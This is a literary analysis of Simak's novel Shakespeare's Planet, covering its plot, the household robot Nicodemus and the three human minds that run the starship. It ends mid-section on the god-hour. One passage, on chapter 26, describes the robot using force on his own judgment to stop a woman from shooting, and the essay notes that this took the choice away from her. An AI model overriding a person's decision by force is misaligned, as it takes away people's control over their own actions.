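# Clifford D. Simak's Shakespeare's Planet (1976): the robot Nicodemus and a ship run by human minds

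## What happens in Shakespeare's Planet?

*Shakespeare's Planet* is a short science-fiction novel by the American writer Clifford D. Simak. Berkley/Putnam published it in New York in 1976. Its hero, Carter Horton, wakes on an unknown planet after about a thousand years of frozen sleep. His three crewmates are dead, and his only company is a robot, Nicodemus, and a starship run by three human minds. The Shakespeare of the title is a human castaway who took the playwright's name from the one book he owned and died before Horton arrived.

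Simak (1904–1988) worked for newspapers from 1929 to 1976, from 1939 at the *Minneapolis Star*, and published his first story in *Wonder Stories* in December 1931, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Simak, Clifford D*. His best-known book is *City* (1952), a set of linked stories in which humans abandon Earth and leave a robot to watch over the intelligent dogs who inherit it. *Way Station* (1963), which won the Hugo Award, is about a Wisconsin farmer who keeps a stopping place for aliens travelling between stars. *Shakespeare's Planet*, published the year Simak retired from newspaper work, also has a loyal robot and a gate between the stars.

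Critics disagree about Simak's late novels. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists *Shakespeare's Planet* among seven that it dismisses as largely silly, with no more than "flashes of the old talent". Miquel Barceló, in his preface to the Spanish translation, *El planeta de Shakespeare*, reports that most commentators consider it one of the two best of Simak's 1970s novels. Neither judgment is strong evidence by itself, since the encyclopedia covers all seven books in one sentence and Barceló was introducing the book to its buyers.

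The novel has thirty-one short chapters, a few of them no more than a page or two long. Most follow Horton. Chapter 1 follows the three minds aboard the starship, chapter 2 follows the dying Shakespeare, and Horton wakes in chapter 3. Simak returns to the three minds in chapters 6, 17, 25 and 30, setting their conversations in italics between Horton's scenes. They discuss what has just happened on the ground and sometimes settle questions Horton has not dared to ask.

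### The voyage and the landing

Readers learn the reason for the voyage late, in chapter 22, when Horton relives a morning of his childhood. He is picking beans by hand in a field below a tower that houses a whole city. The world economy had collapsed less than five centuries earlier, and the communal society that followed had little fuel and needed every bit of land for crops. Within a few centuries that society also showed signs of failing, and engineers began designing starships to look for planets where people could start again.

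Horton's ship carried four travellers in cold sleep: Horton, a geologist; Helen, a biologist and chemist whom he loved; Mary; and Tom. An anaesthetic suspends the cells until the cold takes effect, the body stays frozen during the journey, and on arrival machines warm it and feed it drugs and nutrients. The sleeper does not age or sense time passing, so to Horton it seems that Helen was alive yesterday. He remembers long arguments over whether the process was sleep or a death followed by a resurrection, and he suspects that people chose the name because it sounded gentle.

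In chapter 7 Horton also learns that the planners kept the ships on the ground for about fifty years after the crews were frozen, while they improved the equipment. Nicodemus explains that nobody told the crews because they might have raised illogical objections.

Horton wakes in an empty cabin with the hatch open onto grassland and dark wooded hills. The starship, which he calls Ship, speaks in his head through an implant and tells him that no other sleepers survived. About a century before the landing, a pump failed and the sleepers' compartments overheated. The robot Nicodemus had time to save only one person, and he started with compartment one, which was Horton's.

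Three people died in the novel, although Barceló's preface puts the number at two. Horton finds three empty compartments beside his own, and in chapter 4 Nicodemus stands by a triple coffin on the frozen world where he and Ship left the bodies.

Accounts also differ on whether one or two thousand years have passed, and the text supports both. Ship gives the time since leaving Earth as 954 years, eight months and nineteen days, and the fifty years on the ground bring Horton's time in cold sleep to slightly more than a thousand years. But Ship has flown at close to the speed of light, so less time has passed on board than on Earth, and Ship warns Horton that it has no reliable figures for this effect. In chapter 15, Horton, who remembers entering cold sleep in about 2455, meets a woman who believes the year is 4784. By those dates, some 2,300 years have passed for everyone else, although she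 admits that travellers easily gain or lose a century or two and that nobody is sure of the calendar.

Ship will not go back. The return would take nearly as long as the journey out, and Horton would arrive as a barbarian from the distant past, an embarrassment to whoever was living there. Horton suspects that Ship simply does not want to return, but he gets no answer when he shouts this at it.

### Carnivore, Shakespeare and the tunnel

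A visitor named Carnivore is already waiting at the foot of the ramp. He is as tall as a man, with tentacles for hands, a bald skull and long tusks. He speaks Horton's language in a broken, cheerful way, having learned it from Shakespeare. He mentions that he has eaten Shakespeare, whom he misses badly.

In chapter 2, the sick Shakespeare instructs Carnivore to eat him as he dies, as a kind of priestly duty. Carnivore agrees out of friendship, against all his instincts. He then nails Shakespeare's skull over the door of the small stone house they had shared and keeps the other bones in a bag, as instructed.

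Shakespeare left his own account in pencilled notes in the margins and on the blank half-pages of his copy of the playwright's complete works. Horton reads them by candlelight in chapter 13 while Carnivore sits across the table asking what Shakespeare wrote. In the first note, he calls Carnivore a monster. Shakespeare had a brain disease, and the drug that held it back was running out. He had also become convinced that Carnivore, a ritual hunter who travels from world to world killing the most dangerous creature on each, would eventually talk himself into counting a sick man as worthy prey. So he planned to have Carnivore kill him out of mercy before that happened. Such a killing would not count towards Carnivore's total, and Shakespeare would escape his last agonies and die laughing at him.

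Horton concludes that Shakespeare was mad. He tells Carnivore that the pages hold mostly prayers and spells, and when he lets slip that Shakespeare called Carnivore a sentimental lout, he passes it off as a term of great affection. The notes are not all delusion, though, since Carnivore later describes himself as a warrior who wants to die in battle, which fits what Shakespeare wrote about Carnivore's people. But nothing Carnivore does in the novel supports Shakespeare's fear that his friend meant to murder him.

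In another long note, after the end of *Pericles*, Shakespeare argued that the human race had scattered among so many worlds that it had lost any common scale of values, and with it any home worth going back to. In a note in chapter 20, he described intelligence as the great polluter, because a thinking creature will always turn its surroundings to its own advantage. He also wrote about the god-hour, a short period each day when some outside presence lays open the minds of those it touches. He guessed that it was aimed at something else nearby, but never found out what.

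All Carnivore wants from the newcomers is a way off the planet. He and Shakespeare had both arrived by tunnel, through a network of gates that unknown builders left across the galaxy. The gate here is a black, mirror-like square about three metres across, set in a dome of rock. A working tunnel shines white, and a traveller who steps in comes out on another world at the second step. This one brings people in, but anyone who tries to leave through it is pushed back by something they cannot see or feel. Nicodemus, who can take on a trade by plugging in a unit called a transmog, offers to try working on the tunnel as an engineer.

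### Elayne, and why the mission no longer matters

At dawn the next day, a woman named Elayne walks up the path from the tunnel. She belongs to a team mapping the network. She speaks Horton's language as a scholar might speak a dead one, and she is delighted to have someone to practise with.

Elayne explains how the gates should work. Each tunnel normally has two boxes beside it. The traveller presses three fingers into three hollows in the smaller box, which uncovers the larger one, and then pushes a button to pick a destination. The buttons carry no marks that anyone can read, so a mapper pushes one blind, records the button and the tunnel, leaves a message for colleagues and goes through. If mappers return often enough to places that they or their colleagues have already visited, they can slowly work out the connections. People can also walk through without choosing a destination, as Carnivore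 and Shakespeare did, and come out somewhere unpredictable. Elayne's team suspects that the builders arranged this to discourage unauthorised users, while Carnivore considers it an excellent way to shake off a pursuer.

Horton doubts the scheme. In chapter 18 he points out that even with a million mappers, a single return would prove almost nothing. Elayne, who has never come back to the same world, can answer him only with faith. She and her colleagues accept that many of them will never get home.

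Elayne shows how little Horton's mission now matters. A few ships like his set out and fewer returned, and by then other people had found better ways to travel. Meanwhile, Earth went through another economic collapse and many small wars, and those who could leave went in every direction. (Elayne calls their ships faster than light in chapter 15, but corrects this in chapter 19, saying that they jumped through time.) Some colonies died and others lost touch, but humans have lived among the stars for many centuries. Nobody goes back to Earth, and Elayne thinks of a ship that is part human and part machine as a legend.

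Horton has found a planet where people can live, as he was sent to do, but long after people found plenty of others without him. Simak gets some comedy out of this in chapter 9, when Nicodemus discovers emeralds and wants to map the deposit for Earth. Horton has to remind him that Earth is no longer their concern.

### The creature in the hill

Nobody can get the tunnel to work. This one has no smaller box, so Elayne concludes that somebody closed the planet on purpose. Nicodemus tries to chisel the control panel out of the rock, but a few millimetres down the stone is as hard as metal. In a ruined settlement nearby, Horton and Elayne find a golden cube with a huge, beautiful creature motionless inside it. Elayne later decides that the cube is stopped time. Horton also climbs an oddly regular cone-shaped hill and feels a throbbing under him, which he takes for his own heartbeat. Beside the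 hill lies Pond, a foul-smelling body of liquid that can think. Pond shows him in pictures that it wants him to take a jarful of it when he leaves.

The remaining question is whether Ship will take Carnivore. Nicodemus knows how to freeze only humans, and the anaesthetic alone would probably kill Carnivore. If he stayed awake, he might wait centuries for the next landing. Horton cannot bring himself to ask Ship for a decision because he is afraid of what it will be. In chapter 25, the three minds agree among themselves not to take Carnivore.

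They never have to give it. The next morning, in chapter 26, Pond screams in Horton's mind, and three white, faceless creatures like upright slugs hop up from the tunnel. The hill splits open and a shapeless, evil thing begins to claw its way out. At the same moment, the creature from the cube breaks free. It looks like a dragon from an old story, but it flies badly and soon falls. Carnivore charges the monster and tears out its throat, while Nicodemus holds back Elayne's gun hand, saying that Carnivore needs this. The dying monster crushes Carnivore and throws him aside.

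As he lies by Pond, Carnivore asks whether they would have taken him with them. Horton says yes, and Carnivore says he always knew it. He asks them to leave his body in the open for the scavengers, as a last gift to other living things.

In chapter 27, Elayne suggests that someone knew the monster was growing on the planet, left the dragon in stopped time to kill it when it hatched, and sealed the tunnel in case the dragon failed. Horton wonders why anyone who knew so much did not just find the egg and destroy it, and he says that he and Elayne have been making up human fables about things beyond their understanding. Simak never confirms her explanation. He also does not say how the slugs knew when to come, although Nicodemus asks.

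The slugs reopen the tunnel. In chapter 28 they lead the others to it, now shining white and fitted with a new control panel, and then hop through. Elayne had agreed to leave aboard Ship, but she changes her mind because the slugs may know how the network works and she feels she has to follow them. She asks Horton to come with her, knowing he cannot, and after one quick kiss she goes into the tunnel alone.

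Horton fills a jar from Pond and carries it back to the camp, where Nicodemus has packed the bags and Shakespeare's book. They have been on the planet for three days. The last chapter ends before take-off, with Horton and Nicodemus on the path back to Ship, where the three minds are waiting. Horton turns to wave goodbye to Shakespeare's skull over the door, and it winks at him, though this may be a trick of the light.

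## What kind of companion is the robot Nicodemus?

Nicodemus is a household robot of the sort that would have worked on Earth as a valet, cook or errand boy. When he first comes through the hatch, in chapter 3, Horton takes him for a clumsy piece of scrap and starts to compare him with the robots on Earth. Ship grants that Horton trained with a mechanical marvel, but says that robot had many parts that could fail on a long voyage, while Nicodemus is so simple that nothing in him will fail.

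Nicodemus introduces himself and apologises for his absence. He had gone out to look over the planet, expecting the drugs to take longer, so Horton woke alone and heard from Ship that his three friends were dead. Nicodemus explains that he could save only one sleeper and chose Horton because Horton was in compartment one. When Horton says that Nicodemus would have let him die in compartment two, Nicodemus answers that he let nobody die, because after the first rescue it was too late for the others. He confirms that he just went by the numbers, and when he asks whether Horton knows a better system, Horton admits that he doesn't.

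The answer is hard to fault, because with time for only one rescue, counting from the end of a row favours nobody for rank or usefulness. But Nicodemus never claims he chose the rule for its fairness, and he may just have started at the beginning. At dinner in chapter 7, Horton admits feeling guilty for surviving. Nicodemus replies that if anyone were to blame it would be himself, and that he feels no guilt either, since he reasons that he did competent work with the technology he had. Then he tells Horton to eat his soup because the roast is getting cold. That night, in chapter 8, Horton lies awake, still bitter that a stupid robot could think of nothing better than numbers.

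### A couple of dozen brains

At the same dinner, Nicodemus explains how he works. He says he can be a chef, and when Horton objects that you either are a chef or you aren't, Nicodemus insists that he has put it exactly right. At that moment he has two brains, his own stupid one and a chef's, and he could add another. The extra brains are his transmogs, and each holds a whole university course. He once counted them but has forgotten the total, and he guesses that he has a couple of dozen.

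Simak had used transmogs before, in "Installment Plan", a story published in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in February 1959. Avi Abrams, quoted in an online Simak bibliography's entry *Installment Plan*, describes them as plug-ins for robot brains and traces the name to "transmogrify", a comic word for changing something into a strange new shape. The robots in that story have also learned to build more of themselves from spare parts. Nicodemus, by contrast, is the only robot aboard his ship, and his transmogs have to do the work of a whole staff.

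In the novel, the planners invent transmogs so that a robot with a tolerable temperament can also be competent. Horton's training robot knew three times as much as the crew, was ten times as capable and rubbed it in with oily good manners. Everybody hated him. Nicodemus explains that the planners foresaw endless friction if such a machine went along, so they chose a humble bumpkin, the kind of robot that people were used to ordering about and that wouldn't resent it. Transmogs supplied the knowledge he lacked. The planners wanted a companion Horton could bear as much as they wanted a competent one, so when Nicodemus runs himself down, he is showing the modesty they wanted in him.

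The chef's transmog serves Nicodemus best. For Horton's first meal he offers vichyssoise, a small slice of roast and half a potato, explaining that a stomach that has done nothing for centuries needs a gentle start. When Horton asks for a cold slice of roast before bed, Nicodemus makes him wait until breakfast. Later he cooks Carnivore's kills over the campfire, putting Elayne's meat on early because she wants hers well done and Horton likes his rare. He asks Horton's permission before giving Elayne the only plate.

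Nicodemus carries another transmog purely for pleasure. In chapter 9 he explains that each robot could add one for a favourite hobby. Others chose stamp collecting or chess, but he chose to be a rockhound, an amateur collector of stones, and this transmog lets him recognise the emeralds. So these supposedly basic robots had tastes of their own before they left Earth.

Two other transmogs fail when Carnivore needs them. The sleep technician transmog doesn't enable Nicodemus to adapt cold sleep to an alien body. The doctor transmog, used in chapter 26, covers only some general principles and the treatment of simple illnesses. Carnivore's ribs are sticking out of his chest, and Nicodemus can offer only an injection for the pain, which Carnivore doesn't want.

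### The work on the tunnel

Of Nicodemus's transmogs, the engineer's has the hardest test, which is the tunnel. In chapter 7 he promises only to try, and warns Horton not to count on the transmog because engineering has many branches and humans probably did not build the tunnel.

In chapter 10, Nicodemus starts work at the control panel. He cannot tell what the instruments are for, or even whether they are instruments. When he reaches for them, his fingers seem to slide over a coating of grease, but none comes off on his hand. He calls the coating a force field, then cheerfully admits that he knows nothing about force fields and that the term just came into his head. When Horton remarks that mechanics use tools and engineers don't, Nicodemus tells him not to be a nuisance and says that everything falls into place when he sees and feels the tools. He also says he will need a mountain of luck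 and would not refuse some divine help.

By the evening, in chapter 12, Nicodemus has sketches and diagrams of what might lie behind the coating and some idea of how to switch it off. The idea comes to nothing, and the next day he fails to chisel his way round to the back of the panel. In chapter 19 he packs up his tools and says he is finished until somebody has a good idea.

The transmog has given Nicodemus skilled hands and a vocabulary, but its engineering knowledge is human and predates the voyage. The people who locked the tunnel had also hardened the stone against anyone who tried to force it. Nicodemus has little success with his chisel, but he works out for himself that the hardening was deliberate. He is less reliable on human history. In chapter 7 he guesses that humans never built faster-than-light ships and reached this part of the galaxy through a tunnel they found on some nearer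 world. Shakespeare and Elayne did come by tunnel, but Elayne says people had already spread from Earth in new kinds of ship.

### Obeying, advising and deciding

The planners wanted a robot who would take orders, and Nicodemus does. In chapter 23 a ball of liquid from Pond rolls up to the campfire. Nicodemus steps towards it, Horton snaps at him to leave it alone, and he stops at once. When Horton then decides to question Pond alone in the dark, Nicodemus calls it the craziest thing he has ever heard and suspects that the place is affecting Horton's mind. Horton goes anyway and forbids anyone to follow. Elayne follows him, but Nicodemus stays by the fire.

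Nicodemus mostly advises Horton, and often manages him without seeming to. In chapter 5, he changes the subject when Horton is about to press Carnivore on having eaten Shakespeare. In the same conversation he offers help with the tunnel before Horton has agreed to anything, and settles the matter by telling Carnivore to count on it. When Elayne has to choose between Ship and the tunnel in chapter 28, Nicodemus gently tells Horton that she must go. In chapter 31, he sees that Horton is reluctant to leave and says it is because Horton misses her. He takes both packs so that Horton can carry his jar of Pond safely, although he admits that he doesn't understand what the jar is for.

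Nicodemus is impatient only with Carnivore. He chases Carnivore away from the tunnel for hovering and giving encouragement. In chapter 19, when Horton suggests letting Carnivore travel awake, Nicodemus says he would kill him within a week because Carnivore gets on his nerves. One of the minds aboard Ship expects in chapter 25 that he will do it sooner or later, though the threat sounds like a joke. Yet when Carnivore complains in chapter 23 that nobody cares what happens to him, Nicodemus promises to take another look at the tunnel in the morning.

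The blog post *Shakespeare's Planet* (2025) praises Nicodemus's humour as one of the best things in the novel. Much of that humour comes from his attention to trivial things at important moments. When the god-hour passes in chapter 23 and the humans come back from their visions, he complains that it has burnt the roast. When the faceless slugs hop up the path and Carnivore demands to know who they are, he replies that they haven't introduced themselves.

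Nicodemus also makes one life-or-death decision without orders from Horton or Ship, when he holds back Elayne's gun hand in chapter 26. Elayne tells him bitterly afterwards that she could have killed the monster before it touched Carnivore, and she may be right. Nicodemus answers that Carnivore needed the kill. He seems to have judged Carnivore's wishes correctly, since the dying Carnivore asks whether the monster is dead and is pleased to hear that it is. But Nicodemus still used force to take the choice away from a human being, and his friend died.

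### The burial of the three crew members

Chapter 4 goes back to the burial that Nicodemus tells Horton about at the end of chapter 3. Ship has landed on a high plateau on a nameless world, among black crags and blue glaciers of frozen hydrogen. The sun is so far away that it looks like a slightly brighter star. Nicodemus stands by the triple coffin and asks whether this is all they can do, because it seems cruel to leave people in such desolation. Ship answers that it looked for a lonely and dignified place where nobody would ever disturb the dead by studying them or putting them on show. Ship says it owed them that and there is nothing else to give.

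Nicodemus tries to memorize the spot, but it looks the same in every direction. Then he considers saying a prayer, which he has never done. He suspects that neither the dead nor any god would accept one from somebody like him. He gets as far as leaving these creatures in the Lord's care and cannot think what comes next. Ship, which has followed his thoughts, suggests that he might impress on the Lord how important they are, or plead for them, though they are past needing it. Nicodemus feels mocked, but Ship denies mocking him.

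Nicodemus also argues that the dead and Earth would expect him to say a few words, and that Ship, having once been human, must have some humanity left in it now. Ship replies that it grieves over the deaths, but that where the bodies lie makes no difference to the dead. Nicodemus still feels that somebody ought to recite something old and solemn, and that they should have found a green and friendly planet. Ship says there are none. He then asks to stay a while, because they can at least show the dead the courtesy of not hurrying away. Ship agrees, since it has all eternity. Nicodemus ends the story by telling Horton that he never managed to say a single word.

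The reasons Nicodemus gives for a speech are matters of duty, though nobody is left to hold him to it. The people who might have expected one are dead or centuries away, and Ship has told him that he need not bother. It is harder to say whether he grieves. Ship expresses sorrow, but Nicodemus speaks only of cruelty and courtesy, so the reader has to infer any grief from his unwillingness to leave.

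Nicodemus starts by imitating. He wants to say what humans say at funerals, but he has only the opening line of a prayer, and no transmog helps him. When the words fail, he stops imitating, and staying by the coffin is his own idea. The impulse may come from a household robot's good manners, with Nicodemus treating the dead as he would treat guests. Even so, his manners are hard to tell from respect, because the dead cannot notice whether he hurries.

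Nicodemus also stands beside Carnivore's body in chapter 27 while Horton and Elayne look for the fallen dragon. Horton compares this to an Irish wake and tells Elayne about the earlier burial. She thinks that staying was better than a prayer, and he agrees. Horton simplifies slightly when he says that Nicodemus thought it wrong for a robot to pray. In chapter 4, Nicodemus doubts that anyone would accept his prayer and then cannot find the words. He doesn't seem to stay out of a belief that the dead live on. At the coffin he had a faint hope that some power might still intercede for them, but in chapter 28 he tells Horton that death is an end, like putting out a light.

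### Does Nicodemus count as a person?

Dewan (2021), in *Towards Posthuman Personhood*, a master's thesis from Başkent University in Ankara, compared Simak's robots with those of Isaac Asimov, the American writer whose Three Laws of Robotics oblige robots to protect and obey humans. Dewan took six criteria of personhood from the philosophers Mary Anne Warren and Susan Leigh Anderson: sentience, emotionality, reason, the capacity to communicate, self-awareness and moral agency. Most of Asimov's robots fall short, in Dewan's view because the Three Laws hold them back. Simak's robots meet all six and come across as human beings "wearing metalface". (The English abstract makes this claim of Simak's robots in general, the Turkish one only of most of them.)

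The finding rests on *City* and three short stories, including "Installment Plan", which Dewan chose partly because they have some of Simak's most detailed robots. Such detailed robots were likely to do well on the six criteria. Dewan lists *Shakespeare's Planet* among the novels with robots but does not analyse it, so the following application of the criteria to Nicodemus is this report's own and takes the terms in their ordinary sense.

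| Criterion | Evidence in the novel |
|---|---|
| Sentience | He enjoys the look of a sunset (chapter 5). The god-hour frightens him, though it only grazes his mind (chapter 5). |
| Emotionality | He loses his temper with Carnivore (chapters 16 and 19) and later softens towards him (chapter 23). |
| Reason | He works out that somebody hardened the rock on purpose, and suggests that the tunnel was locked to keep something in (chapter 19). |
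| Communication | He jokes, argues and consoles, and he reads a slug's gestures as thanks to Carnivore (chapter 26). |
| Self-awareness | He describes his own limits and calls himself the next best thing to a human (chapters 5 and 7). |
| Moral agency | He keeps vigil over the dead (chapters 4 and 27) and stops Elayne from shooting for Carnivore's sake (chapter 26). |

Nicodemus meets all six criteria, though the evidence for sentience is the weakest. He never feels pain in the story, and we know what he does feel mostly from what he says. His moral agency is much clearer, because he acts on his own idea of what he owes others, even when Ship sees no point in it or Elayne is furious with him.

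Nicodemus himself would probably not accept this result. In chapter 7 Horton asks why the planners sent a human at all when a robot with transmogs could do the work. Nicodemus replies that robots lack a human quality that no engineer has been able to build. He says a robot will observe correctly and decide well nine times out of ten, but will go wrong the tenth time because it sees the problem as a robot would. He says this to comfort a lonely man, and Horton tells him that it helps. He does not say what the missing quality is, and none of the six criteria obviously corresponds to it. He also makes no mistake in the novel that clearly comes from lacking it. When Carnivore charges the monster, Elayne is the one who cannot see why anyone would let him do it, and Horton has to explain to her what the robot meant.

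## How do three human minds run a ship, and why have they not become one?

Ship is the joint mind of a monk, a scientist and a society woman known as the grande dame. They gave up their bodies before the voyage, and their living brains now control the vessel. In chapter 7, Nicodemus tells Horton that engineers used the fifty-year delay to improve the brains' life support and the link between brain and machine, which became almost infallible. The three were also meant to become a single mind, but after nearly a thousand years they have managed it only for moments at a time.

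### Why they gave up their bodies

On Earth the three let people think they were making a sacrifice. By chapter 1 each has come to suspect, separately and only in moments of honesty, that the real motive was selfishness. Their conversations in chapters 6 and 17 give the details.

The monk confesses first, in chapter 6, and only to himself. He is honest because the god-hour has just brushed against Ship and frightened him. People took him for a saint, but he was a coward who agreed to serve science because it might put off his death. He had entered the monastery out of fear too, hoping for an easy job that would shelter him from the world. He found it hard but was too frightened to admit his mistake. Others saw his timidity as devotion, and a magazine profile made him a symbol of faith in a materialist age. When his abbot died, he could have had the post, but he asked to keep his simple cell.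 He used to think the order agreed out of respect. Now he suspects the other monks knew he would be useless as abbot and were relieved.

In chapter 17, the grande dame takes her turn at examining her motives. She had spent her life chairing committees, and she calmed her nerves by telling herself that Ship was just another committee. She encouraged people to think she was sacrificing herself for humanity, though she never saw it that way. She wanted the honour, and when the planners decided that one of the three should be a woman, she couldn't turn down so much publicity. Then she finds a less flattering reason. All that activity had kept her from thinking about her broken marriages and the emptiness she felt as the years passed, and she had come to see herself as a failure.

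The scientist, an astronomer, says he never had any doubts. He schemed for his place and quietly asked friends to back him. Unlike the grande dame, he avoided publicity, and he worked for his own satisfaction, not for Earth. He first denies acting out of fear, then concedes that there may have been some. He was getting old, and he could not bear to die with so much left to observe.

The monk describes the crew as a selfish scientist, a woman hungry for glory and a monk who was afraid. He says he is no longer afraid, because they have succeeded. The scientist tells him to show some humility, and the monk replies that he was humble all his life on Earth and has given it up.

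These confessions don't last. In chapter 25 the grande dame returns to the story she had retracted in chapter 17, that she was a generous woman who gave up her body and the comfort of death for the cause, and the monk calls it vanity.

### What melding is

Richard Parks's 2011 review, *Shakespeare's Planet*, describes the three minds as "trying to meld into one great consciousness". In chapter 1, Simak writes that they sometimes become one mind, which does not know that it was ever three. Melding is therefore more than close cooperation, because while it lasts there is no monk, scientist or grande dame left to notice it. It also seems to add a new dimension that makes the combined mind greater than the sum of the three. Simak describes how this feels but not what the combined mind can do that three separate minds cannot.

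To meld into one mind, the three must first become Ship, dropping everything they used to be and feeling the vessel as themselves. They are already Ship most of the time. They take pride in it and sometimes feel a kind of holiness, as though related to the stars. They must then stop noticing Ship. In their best moments it fades from their awareness, and the single mind seems to travel through space by itself, at home there and no longer helpless.

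The monk hopes the three will go beyond both steps and become pure mind, able to wander for ever without Ship or their brains. Unlike the passing sense that Ship has faded, this would save him from dying when Ship eventually falls apart, as he knows it will. In chapter 6 he considers becoming pure mind a very remote possibility. By chapter 17 he is sure it will happen, though he has learned nothing new in between.

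### What keeps them apart

The three are still attached to who they were. In chapter 1 each broods in private over old triumphs and regrets, and sometimes two of them talk without the third. They are ashamed of this because they know it delays melding. They also know they do it out of an instinct to avoid the final loss of personal identity, which Simak calls the one real terror that living things connect with death. The monk, and to some extent the scientist, boarded Ship to escape death, but melding requires them to accept the part of it that frightens people most.

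In chapter 17 the scientist listens in on the grande dame's thoughts, and she accuses him of spying. He answers that they are one mind, or ought to be. The monk then tells a story about eternity, in which a bird brushes a mountain with its wing once every thousand years. When the bird has worn the mountain flat, eternity has only just begun. The scientist objects that ordinary erosion would have levelled the mountain long before. The grande dame wishes she had known the story on Earth, because it would have brought the house down at one of her speeches. After centuries together, each still reacts as they would have on Earth.

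They also still have habits from when they had bodies. In chapter 6 the monk catches himself thinking like a man of flesh and bone. The scientist, who is more patient about this, says in chapter 17 that people took about two million years to become human and that nobody can take that off like a suit of clothes. He thinks the three are developing roughly as planned, if slowly, and may get there in another thousand years.

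Their fear of empty space is harder to interpret, because it has also pushed them together. In chapter 25 the grande dame says that they have only ever joined like three frightened children huddling for protection. The scientist admits to himself that he was as frightened as the other two, although he should have known better. He kept telling himself that space is not really empty, since it contains thinly scattered matter, much of it in fairly complex molecules, but this didn't help. The cold and desolation made him feel insignificant, which he could not accept because he believes that life is the only thing in the universe with any meaning.

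The monk replies that there were also times when they got past the panic. They stopped huddling, forgot about Ship and crossed the emptiness as if they were strolling through a park. He thinks this happened only when they could bear no more and something gave way like a safety valve. The scientist remembers it too, and the memory gives him some hope.

Earlier in the same conversation, however, the monk gives a less dramatic explanation. He says they joined out of boredom, deep in space, with nothing to distract them and no petty quarrels left. Whether the cause was boredom or terror, the three melded only after wearing themselves out, not by trying to. If that is right, a planet is a bad place for melding, because it keeps giving them new things to argue about. None of them says so, though the grande dame has wished since chapter 6 that they had never landed.

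In chapter 25 she complains that they are all far too human, touchy and petty. The monk would love to see the faces of the neurologists and psychologists who planned the project if they learned how it turned out. The three make no breakthrough after this. According to Schlock Value's 2017 review, *Shakespeare's Planet*, they are still a long way from becoming one mind. They have melded briefly in the past, but they can't do it at will or make it last.

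### How Ship treats Horton

Ship calls itself "we" when it speaks to Horton, and at first it calls him Mr Horton. He finds its calm arrogant. On his first evening awake, it interrupts his talk with Nicodemus to send him to bed, and when he calls to it in the dark in chapter 8, it tells him to go to sleep. Horton tells it to go to hell and to stop treating him like a baby.

Ship then becomes gentler. It tells Horton that it isn't asking him to forget, because memory is precious and he should hold on to it while he grieves. It says it grieves with him because it remembers Earth too. Holding on to memory may be good advice for Horton, but it would not help the three minds become one, since their old memories are part of what keeps them apart.

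Ship also watches over Horton, sometimes more closely than he might like. In chapter 14 it says it tried to follow Shakespeare's notes through Horton's mind as he read them, and it asks about the parts it missed. It warns him that it senses a second intelligence near the camp, which seems to be hiding, and checks that he and Nicodemus are armed. It asks them both what they think of Carnivore. By chapter 25 the three minds also know what passed between Horton and Pond. The grande dame doesn't object to their knowing this, though she was furious when the scientist listened to her own thoughts.

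In private they discuss Horton more coldly. In chapter 25 they expect Elayne to join the voyage, and the grande dame looks forward to having two humans awake on board for a few months. The scientist says they cannot spare that long. Human passengers are a vital resource and grow old, so they must soon go back into cold sleep.

### Why Ship will not return to Earth

In chapter 7 Nicodemus says that the planners allowed about two centuries, perhaps a little more, for a ship to return with news of a planet where people could live. Ship has now found such a planet and refuses to report it. Elayne's account largely supports Ship's argument that people have forgotten the mission and would have no use for the crew.

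Ship may be right about Earth, but Horton suspects that it also has reasons of its own for not going back, and his suspicion looks well founded. In chapters 6, 17 and 25, none of the three minds expresses any wish to return. The scientist says that he no longer belongs to Earth and doesn't think it matters that his discoveries will never reach it. The monk wants as much time as possible to become pure mind. When Horton asks, Ship says that it would have gone on searching for a million years if necessary.

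No one else aboard can overrule Ship. Horton asks who decided to carry on after his three crewmates died, and Nicodemus replies that no one did, because nobody ever suggested turning back. Nicodemus doesn't know where Ship will go next and suspects that Ship doesn't know either. In chapter 15 Horton tells Elayne that the destination is up to Ship, and in chapter 21 he tells Carnivore that taking him along is up to Ship too.

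Elayne first assumes that Horton talks about Ship as a person because people have always talked about their machines that way. He explains that Ship is in fact three people. Nicodemus is the only artificial mind aboard, and he does not choose the course. When Ship overrules Horton, former human beings are making the decision, and most of what they want is recognisably human.

Cordwainer Smith's *Three To A Given Star* (1965) had already sent three transformed volunteers into space permanently. Folly, once a beautiful woman, killed herself, and after doctors revived her she asked for something dangerous to do. She is now a ship eleven metres long. Samm, who volunteered when his grown-up children lost interest in him, is now a steel giant two hundred metres tall. Finsternis is a black cube that can blot out a sun. The three are travelling to a distant planet to deal with man-eating creatures.

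Smith's volunteers, like Simak's, had private reasons for taking on a public duty. Folly says that she and her companions are happier than they were among people, though she misses baths and lipstick and isn't sure whether she still has a body somewhere inside the ship. Unlike Simak's three, Smith's aren't expected to become one mind, and Finsternis will barely talk to the others. The Instrumentality, which made them, considers them too dangerous to come near Earth, so it has ordered them not to return and fitted them with devices that will destroy them if they try. Simak's three are under no such orders and stay away by choice.

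### Do the three minds matter to the story?

The Schlock Value review finds that the three minds "never impacted the story" and mostly set the tone and convey Simak's message. This is largely true of the three days on the planet. Ship's warning about a hidden intelligence has no effect on events, and nobody has to act on its refusal to take Carnivore. The three minds play no part in the fight with the monster or the reopening of the tunnel.

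It is not true of the book as a whole. Horton is on the planet because Ship kept searching for centuries, and he cannot go home because Ship won't take him. The scene in which the three decide against taking Carnivore also changes how Carnivore's death reads. Horton may be guessing or just being kind when he assures Carnivore that they would have taken him, but the reader has seen the three decide and knows that it isn't true.

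The critic Colin Manlove made a different complaint in 1986, that Ship loses its mystery once it proves to be human minds learning to cooperate. Ship does become less imposing. In chapter 4 it tells Nicodemus that it is beyond mockery, and two chapters later the monk compares himself to a trembling mouse. But Simak doesn't build up a mystery first, since the novel's opening words reveal that there are three minds. The melded mind remains mysterious, because the reader learns about it only from chapter 1 and from what the three remember afterwards.

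The bickering minds are more interesting than the stock figures for faith, reason and good works that they resemble. The monk has never managed to believe in eternal life, the scientist's knowledge of space does nothing to calm him, and the grande dame can hardly remember which causes she supported. These details complicate Parks's argument, made in a review, that Simak's characters are really points of view.

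## Does the novel favour giving up the separate self?

Ship's three minds volunteered to become one. Horton made no such choice, but on each of his first two evenings on the planet something seizes his mind and starts to make it part of something larger. On the third evening he goes to Pond to find out why.

### The god-hour

The first god-hour comes at sunset in chapter 5, as Horton turns to climb the ramp into Ship. An unseen force holds him rigid. He feels stripped of every defence, as though somebody could read him down to his last hope, and he wonders whether God has come to judge him. He wants to pull his skin back around himself and hide. Then his mind expands until it seems to fill the universe. For an instant he thinks he sees what everything means, and a moment later he is hanging on to the handrail.

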